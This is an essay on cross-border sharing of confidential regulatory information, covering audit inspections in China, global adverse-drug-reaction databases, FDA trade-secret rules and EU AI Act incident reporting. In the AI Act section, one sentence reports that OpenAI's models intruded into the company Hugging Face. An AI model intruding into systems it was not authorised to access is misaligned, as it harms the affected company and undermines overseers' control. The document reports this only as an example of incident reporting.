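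In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to the mainland by a PCAOB chair since the 2022 agreement, and that the American side insisted on the same standards and full access as before. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the agreement.

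### Safeguards or a threat

The GDPR set the conditions for a lawful transfer, and securities regulators on both sides wanted the exchange to continue. Once they had agreed on safeguards that the data protection authorities accepted, few obstacles remained. Threatening European regulators would have achieved less, because those regulators could not waive the rights of the people whose data they held.

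The PCAOB had a written agreement with China in 2013, but it did not work because the Chinese authorities could still refuse to cooperate. PCAOB chair Erica Williams said in December 2022 that access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). The PCAOB had an interest in praising the law that gave it this leverage, but the timing supports her. More than a decade of negotiation had failed before the Act, and China agreed to inspections within two years of it.

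The CSRC began helping the PCAOB obtain documents for investigations in April 2022, four months before the agreement. China published a draft revision of Regulation 29 the same month, but the final version took effect only on 31 March 2023, after the first inspections were over, so the Chinese authorities could evidently approve access under the old rules once they wanted to. The revision kept their control in place. *Provisions on Strengthening the Work Associated with the Administration of Confidentiality* (Mok, 2023) reports that all accounting files still go through government procedures when a Chinese company lists abroad.

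The threat was credible partly because the SEC had little discretion. It might have hesitated to ban trading in shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, many of them owned by Americans, but the Act required a ban once the PCAOB had made enough findings. The PCAOB must reconsider its position on access at least once a year. The pressure on China will last only as long as Chinese companies want American investors and the PCAOB is willing to make a finding that could hurt those investors too.

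## Pooling reports of adverse drug reactions

Medicines regulators have pooled reports of suspected side effects since 1968, without a threat like the one that opened Chinese audit files. More than 180 countries and regions now take part. The exchange grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative harmed about 10,000 children before doctors in different countries put the evidence together.

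### How news of thalidomide travelled

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957. The drug quickly reached more than 46 countries under various brand names, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. Many women took it for morning sickness. If they took it while the embryo's limbs were forming, the child could be born without arms, with the hands attached to the shoulders.

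*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes an early warning about a different harm. Leslie Florence wrote to the British Medical Journal about patients who had taken thalidomide for between eight months and two years. They had tingling feet and hands, cold extremities and cramps at night, and improved after they stopped taking the drug.

The birth defects took longer to explain. Reports of malformed newborns appeared in 1959, and people in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium suspected genes, pollution and nuclear radiation. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* credits the German geneticist Widukind Lenz with first linking the defects to thalidomide, in November 1961. William McBride in Australia suggested the same link at about the same time. In January 1962 The Lancet published a letter from Lenz, and the American heart specialist Helen Taussig heard about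 the disaster from one of her students. She crossed the Atlantic to investigate. Germany and several other countries took the drug off the market between 1961 and 1962, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

Secrecy law plays little part in the history of thalidomide. Few countries had an office that collected reports of side effects, so most authorities had nothing to withhold. Each doctor saw at most a handful of affected children, but the defect was so rare and striking that doctors noticed it. If the drug had caused heart attacks in older patients, it might have taken far longer for anyone to suspect it, because heart attacks are common and only a count would have shown an increase.

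### From ten countries to 44 million reports

In 1963 the World Health Assembly, the meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, adopted a resolution on the need to spread information about adverse drug reactions quickly. The resolution later led to a pilot project, as *Pharmacovigilance* describes. The project became the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring, which began in 1968 with ten countries that already had national reporting systems, according to *WHODrug*.

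The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a non-profit foundation set up in Sweden in 1978, runs the programme under an agreement between the Swedish government and WHO. It also maintains the programme's global database, VigiBase, which held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026 (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*). The programme has more members than that, presumably because some have yet to send any reports.

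*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found that about 70% of the reports arrived in the past ten years. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a new resolution on drug safety monitoring, which WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* lists as WHA79.11.

### From the doctor to the database

A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient reports the case to a national centre set up by the health ministry or another national authority. Patients and drug companies can also report. The centre reviews each report and sends it to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, published by the Uppsala centre, asks members to send reports at least once a quarter, in a standard electronic format. In return, members can search the pooled reports in VigiBase and hear early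 about possible safety problems.

The format has fields for the patient's age and sex, the drugs, the reaction, the dates and the outcome. Shared dictionaries give each drug and each medical term a code. Reports on Contergan, thalidomide's West German brand, and reports on the drug under other names would now count as reports on one substance.

Reports from the EU go first into EudraVigilance, the EU's own database, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then passes them to Uppsala. It has done so regularly since 2017, according to the EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*.

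Reports in VigiBase are anonymous and often contain much less than the national centre knows. VigiBase no longer holds even patients' initials. Members can search the database with Uppsala's own tools, and since April 2015 anyone has been able to look up information on the VigiAccess website, as *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* notes.

Researchers and companies that want more can pay for a custom search. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches*, the files leave out narratives (the reporter's written account of the case), medical history and laboratory tests, and give age groups and regions instead of exact ages and countries. Users must show that they are professionally qualified and accept a document describing the limitations of the data. Uppsala is at least as worried about recipients misinterpreting the data as about them passing it on, whereas bank secrecy rules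 mostly restrict whom a recipient may tell.

### How analysts find a signal

A signal is an early concern about a possible safety problem, backed by some evidence. Analysts cannot use VigiBase to work out how often a drug causes a reaction, because the database does not show how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. But they can check whether a reaction appears unusually often in the reports on one drug compared with the rest of the database.

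Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 1,000 mention a certain drug and 2,000 mention liver failure. If the drug and liver failure were unrelated, the expected number of reports mentioning both would be 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2. The information component compares this with the number observed:

information component = log2((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

If 12 reports mention both, the result is log2(12.5 / 2.5) = log2(5), or about 2.3. A result of zero would mean the database held as many such reports as expected, and each additional point means the ratio doubles.

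The two halves in the formula keep very small numbers from producing dramatic results. Analysts also calculate a 95% interval around the value and usually look further only if its lower end is above zero:

| Observed | Expected | Observed divided by expected | Information component | Lower end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
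| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.6 | −2.2 |

A single report of a very rare combination is 100 times the expected number, but its interval reaches far below zero because it is only one report. Duplicates matter for the same reason. If six of the 12 liver reports were copies, the signal would become borderline.

A large volume of reports about another product can also weaken a signal by raising the expected number. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 13.9% of all VigiBase reports concern a COVID-19 vaccine, so they excluded those reports when looking for signals. They used a related measure, the reaction's share of the drug's reports divided by its share of all other reports (about 6 in the liver example), and also required at least five reports.

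Even a strong signal may have an explanation other than harm from the drug. Doctors might prescribe the drug mainly to people whose livers are already failing, or a news story might have prompted patients to report. Specialists therefore read the individual reports to check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, as it did for Florence's patients, and whether something else could have caused it. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to understand data on side effects*, the analysis often finds no link. The centre considers VigiBase suitable for generating hypotheses but not for testing them. To test one, researchers need other evidence, such as a study comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

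### Who can see European reports

The EudraVigilance access policy that the European Medicines Agency (2025) revised in April 2025 divides each report into 272 fields and sets out who may see them:

| Who | Fields | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulators in the European Economic Area (EEA), EMA and the European Commission | 272 | Authorised staff only |
| Companies with an authorised medicine | 228 | They must ask for narratives, but can see every field of reports they submitted |
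| Academic researchers in the EEA | 228 | A research request and a signed confidentiality undertaking |
| WHO and regulators outside the EU | 134 | No narratives or test results, and regulators must request the data |
| The public | 53 | Only reports that people sent in spontaneously |

A drug company can see more of a European adverse reaction report than a foreign medicines regulator can. The gap is widest for information about the patient, where companies can see 87 fields and foreign regulators 16. Companies need the detail because they have a legal duty to monitor their medicines, but regulators also have safety duties. Data protection law seems to account for much of the difference. The GDPR binds the companies and European researchers, while transfers to authorities outside the EU must meet additional conditions.

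The public website also withholds some details for data protection, because someone who knew which country a report came from might be able to work out who the patient was, especially if the reaction was rare. Many case numbers include a country code, so the website replaces them with arbitrary numbers. It shows "EEA Regulator" in place of the name of the national authority that sent the report.

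The 2025 revision tightened the rules for researchers. EMA now gives its more detailed extracts only to institutions in the EEA. It also removed two free-text fields from these extracts because the fields occasionally contained personal data. Researchers may not pass the data on, and they must propose a check to prevent anyone from identifying patients in their publications. EMA does not judge whether the research is sound.

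### What the UK regulator lost

Before Brexit, the British medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), could see every field in EudraVigilance. EU law reserves that access for member states' authorities, so the MHRA lost it, although the reports were no more sensitive than before. *Evaluation of United Kingdom (UK)—Windsor Framework and Comparison Against European Union* describes the access it kept as read-only and limited to products available in Northern Ireland. For other medicines, the MHRA can request the 134-field version, like other non-EU regulators.

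The EU also lost information. *Brexit*, a guide to handling British safety data, explains that companies no longer have to send EudraVigilance their reports of non-serious reactions in the UK. The EU and the UK both still contribute to VigiBase, where each can find some of the other's reports, but the European ones don't include narratives or test results.

It is unclear how much harm this has done. Before the UK left, an alliance of drug companies, health service bodies and charities predicted delays of up to two months in detecting signals and up to five months in managing them, according to Citeline's *Brexit Could Weaken Drug Safety Systems In Both UK And EU*. These organisations wanted cooperation to continue, and their prediction is not evidence of what happened afterwards.

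### What missing detail costs

Removing personal details makes duplicate reports harder to find. The same case can enter VigiBase more than once because a doctor and a patient both reported it, or because several companies read about it in the same journal and each reported it. Barrett and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre tested a new program for finding duplicates. They ran it on duplicates that national authorities in four countries had identified, along with some they had identified themselves.

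For drugs, the program found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the source. The centre's older program had found between 24% and 53%. Even a human expert could not have identified some of the pairs that the program missed, because the anonymous versions of the reports did not contain enough information. National authorities knew from their fuller files that these reports matched.

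Wrongly marking reports as duplicates can be just as harmful as missing duplicates, because it removes genuine reports. In one African country with 19,042 reports, removing the older program's suspected duplicates would have eliminated about 30% of them. A doctor checked 15 of the suspected pairs, and none was a duplicate. The program had treated reports as suspiciously similar because they shared combinations of drugs and reactions that were common locally but rare in the rest of the world. The new program would have eliminated fewer than 2% of the reports, though only 6 of the 15 suspected pairs that were checked were real duplicates.

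Estimates of how many duplicates VigiBase contains vary widely. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, a study of cancer drugs, excluded the 2% of reports that Uppsala suspected of being duplicates in December 2022. Panajotovikj and Mestres applied their own method to the database three years later and removed almost 7%. They also found that VigiBase included more than half of the reports in the main American database, so a researcher who combined the two without checking for overlap would count millions of reports twice.

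Keeping the same case number when one organisation passes a report to another would solve part of the problem without revealing anything about the patient. The standard format has a field for such numbers, but Barrett and colleagues could reliably link only about 65,000 pairs of reports this way. Designers of AI incident databases must also decide what to keep when they remove names.

Reports lack detail partly because of anonymity and partly because reporters leave fields blank. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, only 76.6% of VigiBase reports give the patient's age and only 5.8% give the patient's weight. A missing weight can make a report of an overdose reaction hard to judge, because a dose that is safe for a large adult may be dangerous for a small one.

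Many reactions never enter any database. Swissmedic's *Vigilance News* attributes continued under-reporting in hospitals to lack of time and complicated paperwork. It describes a project in southern Switzerland that uses language software to search discharge summaries for unreported reactions. Under-reporting also varies between countries and between drugs, which can distort comparisons. National centres in the programme cover 99% of the world's population, but WHO's African region supplies only 1.6% of VigiBase reports, excluding those about COVID-19 vaccination. People there may take fewer medicines, but a side effect specific to African patients could still go unnoticed for a long time.

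### Why countries agreed to share

An Icelandic or Danish bank supervisor that passed on a frank warning could have hurt a bank that mattered to its own country. A medicines centre that sends reports to Uppsala risks much less, because each report is only a suspicion about one patient. In return, the centre gets access to millions of other reports. A small country relying on its own reports could wait decades before it had enough cases of a rare reaction to show a pattern.

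The number of products also helps. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 8,485 drugs across VigiBase and three national databases. Analysts need this variety to calculate how many reports to expect, and it lets a country join without singling out any company. The standard format and shared dictionaries make the reports comparable, so members do not have to negotiate the contents of every exchange.

Companies also have less to protect in adverse reaction reports than in their unpublished trial results and manufacturing data, which they guard much more closely. A typical report describes what happened to a patient who took a medicine already on sale, and reveals little about how the company makes it.

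Reporting is also largely separate from punishment. A doctor who files a report does not have to prove that the drug caused the reaction or admit to a mistake, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has no power to fine a company or withdraw a drug. However, national regulators can act on a signal, and companies must report by law. Lawyers also submit 2.5% of the reports in the main American database, which suggests that some people see a report as a step towards a lawsuit.

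It is hard to say which of these conditions mattered most, because the programme had most of them from early on. Its members have also kept some limits on openness. Uppsala will not tell outside users which country a report came from, partly because of the members' agreements with one another.

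## Trade secrets and the US Food and Drug Administration

American law long kept drug companies' manufacturing methods secret, even from friendly governments. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors write a report on each drug factory they visit, describing how it works and any problems they found. Until 2017, the FDA left trade secrets out of the reports it sent to European authorities unless the company agreed to release them. Those authorities had been sending the FDA complete reports since 2003, according to FDAnews' *FDA, EMA Agree to Expanded Sharing of Inspection Information* (2017).

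### A ban with a short list of exceptions

The FDA's caution came from section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. As it stands in the U.S. Code, the section bars anyone from revealing a trade secret about a "method or process" that the FDA obtained through its main powers, such as inspecting factories and reviewing new drugs. Officials may disclose the secret only within the US health department, which includes the FDA, and to courts hearing cases under the Act.

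Section 301(j)'s list of permitted recipients leaves out foreign regulators and the rest of the US government. FDA rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) let other federal departments see many of the agency's confidential records, but not the manufacturing secrets that section 301(j) protects. The Trade Secrets Act is more flexible because it allows any disclosure that another law authorises, whereas the FDA could not add a recipient to section 301(j) by regulation.

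But the section covers only how a company makes a drug. Information about the drug's effects on patients is usually confidential commercial information, a separate category that the FDA has had more freedom to share.

### What the FDA could send abroad

The FDA's regulation on foreign governments, 21 CFR 20.89, gives foreign officials the same status as any member of the public, with important exceptions that FindLaw reproduces. A 1993 rule allowed the FDA to give foreign regulators non-public information about a product's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA described the safeguards more explicitly after receiving comments on its proposal, according to Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization*.

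To receive confidential commercial information from the FDA, a foreign agency must show in writing that it has the authority to protect the information. It must also promise not to disclose the information without written permission from the company or confirmation from the FDA that the information is no longer confidential. The FDA must have either the company's consent or a public health reason for sharing.

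The regulation required the company's express written consent before the FDA could share manufacturing secrets with foreign regulators. The one exception was that a foreign scientist visiting the FDA for a joint review or long-term training could see them without consent if the work required it and the FDA kept physical control of the documents.

Removing trade secrets from an inspection report could make it much less useful. For example, an inspector might find that a company heats vials too briefly to sterilise them. If the temperature and duration are part of a secret process, the redacted report may show only that the inspector criticised the sterilisation step. A European reader could not then tell whether the problem was poor paperwork or a danger to patients.

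### The 2012 amendment

In July 2012 Congress added section 708(c) to the Act to let the FDA share manufacturing secrets with foreign governments. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires the FDA's commissioner to first certify that the foreign government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. The commissioner cannot delegate this decision. The foreign government must also agree in writing to keep the information secret until the company permits disclosure or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

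Even then, the FDA may share manufacturing secrets only in certain circumstances:

| Information | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential commercial information, such as unpublished trial results | A written promise of secrecy, plus the company's consent or a public health reason | The same |
| Manufacturing secrets from a factory inspection | The company's written consent | Also to a certified government that could obtain them by other means, for civil regulatory use only |
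| Other manufacturing secrets | The company's written consent | Also to a certified government, for an investigation or as a warning, if the drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death |

The FDA still cannot send a company's secret process to a foreign regulator just to help it review a promising new drug. A certified government also cannot use the secrets in an inspection report to prosecute the company for a crime. The amendment does not require the FDA to share trade secrets.

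The FDA can include trade secrets in a warning to a foreign government only if the commissioner has certified that government and both sides have signed an agreement. The FDA could still tell an uncertified government that a drug was dangerous, but it would have to leave out any secret manufacturing details that explained why.

Congress also let the FDA refuse freedom of information requests for certain drug information that a foreign agency has supplied in confidence under a written agreement. If the agreement sets no time limit, this protection lasts at most 36 months. It does not apply to demands from Congress or orders from American courts.

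### Five years from the law to the first complete reports

NovaMedica (2016) reports that in June 2016 Dara Corrigan, the FDA's associate commissioner for global regulatory policy, said the agency's policy still prevented it from sharing trade secrets in inspection reports. The law had allowed such sharing for almost four years by then, so the remaining obstacles were certification, an agreement and the FDA's own policy.

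In August 2017 the FDA announced that it would share complete inspection reports with the European Commission's health department and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Both had signed a commitment, which the FDA publishes, to use trade secrets from inspections only for civil and administrative purposes. They also promised to tell the FDA about any attempt by a court or parliament to obtain FDA information, if the court or parliament allowed them to.

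The European Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) promised secrecy, but their commitment is not legally binding, and EU law gives the public a right to request documents from EU bodies. The two bodies could promise only to invoke the law's exceptions in good faith, including one for commercial interests. American companies therefore had some reason to worry that an EU court might interpret those exceptions narrowly.

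The commitment also did not immediately give complete reports to the national inspectorates that check factories in Europe. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA first had to sign a similar commitment with each member state. Until a country had its own commitment, EMA could still send its regulator confidential information from the FDA, except trade secrets.

### Relying on each other's inspections

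Complete reports made it easier for each side to accept the other's inspections instead of repeating them. The EU and the United States had agreed to do this for medicines in 1998 but never fully carried out the agreement. Pink Sheet's *FDA Mutual Reliance With EU On Inspections Is Slow Going* reported that the FDA was still doing more than 40% of its inspections in Europe, even though it acknowledged needing to spend the money elsewhere.

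A revised agreement took effect on 1 November 2017, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The FDA had to assess each country's inspectors separately, and it did not recognise the last EU authority for human medicines, Slovakia's, until July 2019. It finished assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines in May 2026.

The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* shows how much it relied on foreign inspectors in the year to September 2025:

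| Location of the factory | Foreign drug inspections the FDA recognised | The FDA's own inspections of drug and device factories |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 368 | 227 |
| United Kingdom | 25 | 51 |
| China | 0 | 218 |
| India | 0 | 217 |

For comparison, the FDA carried out 621 foreign drug inspections of its own in fiscal year 2023, according to *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The agreements probably replaced at most 393 FDA inspections in 2025, the number of recognised inspections, since the FDA might not have visited all those factories that year. The annual report does not count cancelled visits or exchanged reports.

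The FDA's continued inspections in Europe are consistent with a working agreement. Many of them were of medical device factories, which the agreement does not cover, and 28 followed complaints or other signs of trouble. The FDA also keeps the right to inspect any factory. It says it aims to move inspectors to riskier sites, of which there are many. In 2025 it made 218 routine and complaint-driven inspections in China, where 6,553 drug and device establishments had registered with it.

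Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries, such as India. In June 2026, the agreement still did not cover human vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma, or medicines used in clinical trials. The FDA had planned to reconsider the vaccines and plasma medicines in July 2025, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

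### The TGN1412 trial

Factory inspections can show whether a company makes a drug properly, but not whether a new drug is safe. Regulators need early trial data to judge that, and companies often keep this data confidential. A 2006 trial in London led to calls for companies to share more of it.

The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells, to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. On 13 March 2006, the research firm Parexel gave it to humans for the first time. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), staff gave infusions to eight healthy men at ten-minute intervals from 8:00 to 9:10 that morning. Six received TGN1412 and two received a placebo.

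Symptoms began one to two hours after the infusions. If the first man fell ill after 90 minutes, staff had given the last man his infusion 20 minutes earlier. All six men who received the drug needed intensive care, some for as long as 16 days. They survived, but one lost fingers and toes, according to NIBSC, the British laboratory that tested the drug. The laboratory found no sign of tampering.

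TGN1412 had triggered a cytokine storm, a massive release of the chemical signals that immune cells use to communicate. Animal tests had not revealed the danger. *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody research, reports that scientists came to suspect that CD28, the molecule the drug targets, differs between monkeys and humans.

Big Issue North's *Hard to swallow* (2012), an article about unpublished drug trials, says that research on a similar drug a decade earlier might have spared the volunteers. But the British regulator, the MHRA, already had reasons for caution. The trial's ethics committee had received advice that cytokine release was possible, though unlikely. The MHRA's medical assessor did not question the measures for dealing with it or the short gap between infusions. Zenopa reports that two Dutch researchers writing in The Lancet concluded from public information alone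 that the drug was unsuitable for healthy people without more laboratory or animal tests.

A secrecy rule therefore probably did not cause the disaster. There is no evidence that another authority had a decisive warning and could not lawfully share it. Confidentiality may have contributed indirectly by allowing companies to leave early results unpublished. Before May 2004, nobody in Britain had to report serious adverse events in such trials to the regulator either, so a warning from the 1990s might never have reached an authority that could share it.

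The FDA's ban on revealing manufacturing secrets would not have mattered. If the FDA had known that a similar antibody had injured someone, its 1993 rule would have allowed it to tell the MHRA, provided the MHRA had given the required promise of secrecy.

### What the British experts recommended

The government appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, who chaired Britain's Commission on Human Medicines. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* describes the gaps the group identified in its interim report. The EU had a database of unexpected serious reactions in trials, but researchers could not access information about past trials that companies had stopped for safety reasons, and there was no international source of such information.

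In its interim advice, the group said companies should look into giving open access to their unpublished animal studies and first human trials (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). In its final report that December, it also wanted regulators to exchange warning signs through a database that would at first be confidential (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, 2006).

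National figures alone could not show how risky first human trials of antibodies like TGN1412 were. The MHRA had approved 40 such trials in about two years. Even if all 40 had gone well, the risk of a disaster in each trial could still have been about 7%, because at that risk, 40 trials in a row would all be safe about one time in twenty. Narrowing the estimate required data from more trials, and regulators in other countries held much of it.

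Companies had shown that they could pool some of this information. From 1991 to 1998, a European association of trial units confidentially collected reports of serious adverse events from its members. It recorded 128 events in about 65,000 trial participations, or roughly one in 500. The association closed in 2003 after losing members, and its successor did not continue the exchange.

### Leaks and lost investment

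Companies object that a process they spent years developing could leak, and that they will invest less if they cannot protect their discoveries. The 2012 amendment limits the risk of leaks by allowing the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections only with governments that could obtain them anyway. For example, an American factory that exports to France may already have to show French inspectors how it works. However, a public health emergency can release a foreign government from its promise of secrecy, perhaps just when a process is most valuable.

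The FDA and its European partners have extended their cooperation repeatedly since 2017, which suggests that they know of no serious leak. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a rival that obtained a secret process would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The effect on investment is also hard to isolate, since many other factors influence where companies develop and make drugs.

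Companies also benefit because they host fewer duplicate inspections. Since July 2019, importers have not had to retest American medicines for human use in the EU if the manufacturer has already done the required tests. EMA now encourages companies to submit FDA inspection reports themselves when they apply to sell a drug, because this can delay or avoid a European inspection.

The objection is stronger for early trial results. A rival that reads about a failed trial can avoid the same mistake for free, while the company that shared its results gets little in return unless others share theirs. Yet the head of Britain's biotechnology industry association welcomed the Duff group's interim report, which had proposed greater openness.

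The issue came up again in January 2016, when one volunteer died and at least four others were injured in a French trial of another drug. The British Pharmacological Society called for early access to the data and argued that "patient safety should outrank commercial sensitivity", but EU rules still allowed companies to withhold early human data from the public. The confidential exchange that the Duff group had proposed would let regulators warn one another without first deciding how much the public should see.

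## The EU AI Act's rules on exchange between authorities

The EU wrote the AI Act's rules on exchanging reports before authorities had many to share. Medicines regulators, by contrast, had exchanged reports for decades before the EU specified who could see each field of a report.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, including those that assess applicants for loans or jobs and those in products such as medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other firms' systems. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it rewrote much of Article 75, on the AI Office, and part of Article 77, on bodies that protect fundamental rights. It left Article 73, on incident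 reports, and Article 78, on confidentiality, unchanged.

### Who receives which report

The provider of an AI system is the firm that develops it and sells it or puts it to use. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer.

Providers must report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The recipient depends on the system:

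| Where the serious incident happens | Who receives the provider's report |
|---|---|
| A high-risk AI system, as a general rule | The market surveillance authority of each country where the incident occurred |
| A high-risk system that a bank provides or uses for its financial services | The national financial supervisor, unless the country has chosen another authority |
| A high-risk system from the same company or group as the general-purpose model underneath it | The AI Office, with exceptions for banks' own systems, regulated products and some others |
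| A general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one of the most capable | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text of the law, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A provider normally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, but 10 if somebody has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

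The European Commission's *Article 74* makes a financial supervisor the AI authority only for systems directly connected with financial services. A bank's credit-scoring system qualifies, but the software that sorts its job applicants probably does not, so one bank may answer to two AI authorities. For AI in products, the AI authority is usually the one that already checks the product.

The 2026 amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, these providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland and its system harms people in Portugal, the AI Office must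 inform the Irish authority. It may also inform the Portuguese authority, but Article 75 requires this only if the AI Office plans to restrict or withdraw the system in Portugal. Banking law gave the home supervisor a similar advantage, and this harmed Icesave's Dutch savers.

Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable models. Developers must report relevant information about them "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers less reluctant to file one. But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so the Commission relies on a code of practice and separate guidelines to apply the definition to models. OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' intrusion into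 the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may not be reportable.

### Duties that have not yet started

Most of the reports on high-risk systems do not exist yet. The amendments postponed the main duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so it probably covers no systems yet.

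Some systems may never come under the reporting duty. The Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market before these dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same, but a private bank could keep using a 2027 scoring system for years without having to report its failures under the Act.

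The guidance is late as well. The law required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and, according to its information on the consultation, took comments until 7 November. The final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reviewed progress in the summer of 2026. Parts of the draft are unfinished, and its entry on how the Commission will inform other authorities is a single line mentioning an alert system.

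A more basic problem is that some EU countries have not yet named all their market surveillance authorities. The deadline was August 2025, and a year later the Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had still not finished. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of the single point of contact that each country must have, while notifications from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were provisional. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 national representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates the Act's application, shared their experiences of market surveillance.

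### Incidents that stay under other laws

Article 73 narrows the reporting duty where another EU law already requires reports. Under the AI Act, providers of AI in medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to stand-alone high-risk systems if the provider has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law.

If an AI system misreads a scan and a patient dies because a doctor relied on it, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law, and Article 73 requires no further report. If the same system regularly performed worse for patients of one ethnic group, the manufacturer might also have to report a breach of fundamental rights. The AI Act's incident files could therefore leave out the death even if they included the discrimination.

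The draft guidance applies the same reasoning to banks, which already report serious computer failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and two other laws. Under the AI Act, banks would have to report only breaches that interfere significantly with people's fundamental rights on a large scale. One example in the guidance is a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects loan applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

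This could leave a gap between the two laws. A scoring system could approve thousands of loans that people cannot repay without crashing or discriminating against anyone. The bank might not consider this a major computer incident under DORA, and the draft would not require the bank to report it under the AI Act. The result could be different if a software company had provided the system, because DORA's duty falls on financial firms and the software company might have no equivalent duty. The draft doesn't settle the point, since it refers to the AI systems themselves as financial entities.

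Article 73 does not apply at all to some products, including cars and aircraft. The 2026 amendments added machinery to that group, although the draft guidance had used machinery as an example of a covered product.

These limits have some justification, because firms do not have to report the same accident twice and a medical device authority is better placed than a general AI authority to judge a misread scan. The medical device authority is normally also the AI authority for medical devices, so the AI authority may already have the report. But a country can choose a different AI authority, which would then have to learn of the death from the medical device authority.

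The limits do more harm when many products rely on one general-purpose model. If an update to the model causes errors in both a hospital's triage tool and a bank's software, the hospital incident may be reported only to the medical device authority and the bank incident only to the financial supervisor. Article 73's duty to notify the Commission probably does not cover reports made under other laws, so the Commission might not see both reports. Each authority could reasonably treat its case as an isolated fault.

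### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 have applied since August 2025, a year earlier than most of the Act.

**Paragraph 1** applies to the Commission, market surveillance authorities, the bodies that assess products before sale, and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain to protect trade secrets and other intellectual property, including source code; inspections, investigations and audits; public and national security; criminal and administrative proceedings; and classified information.

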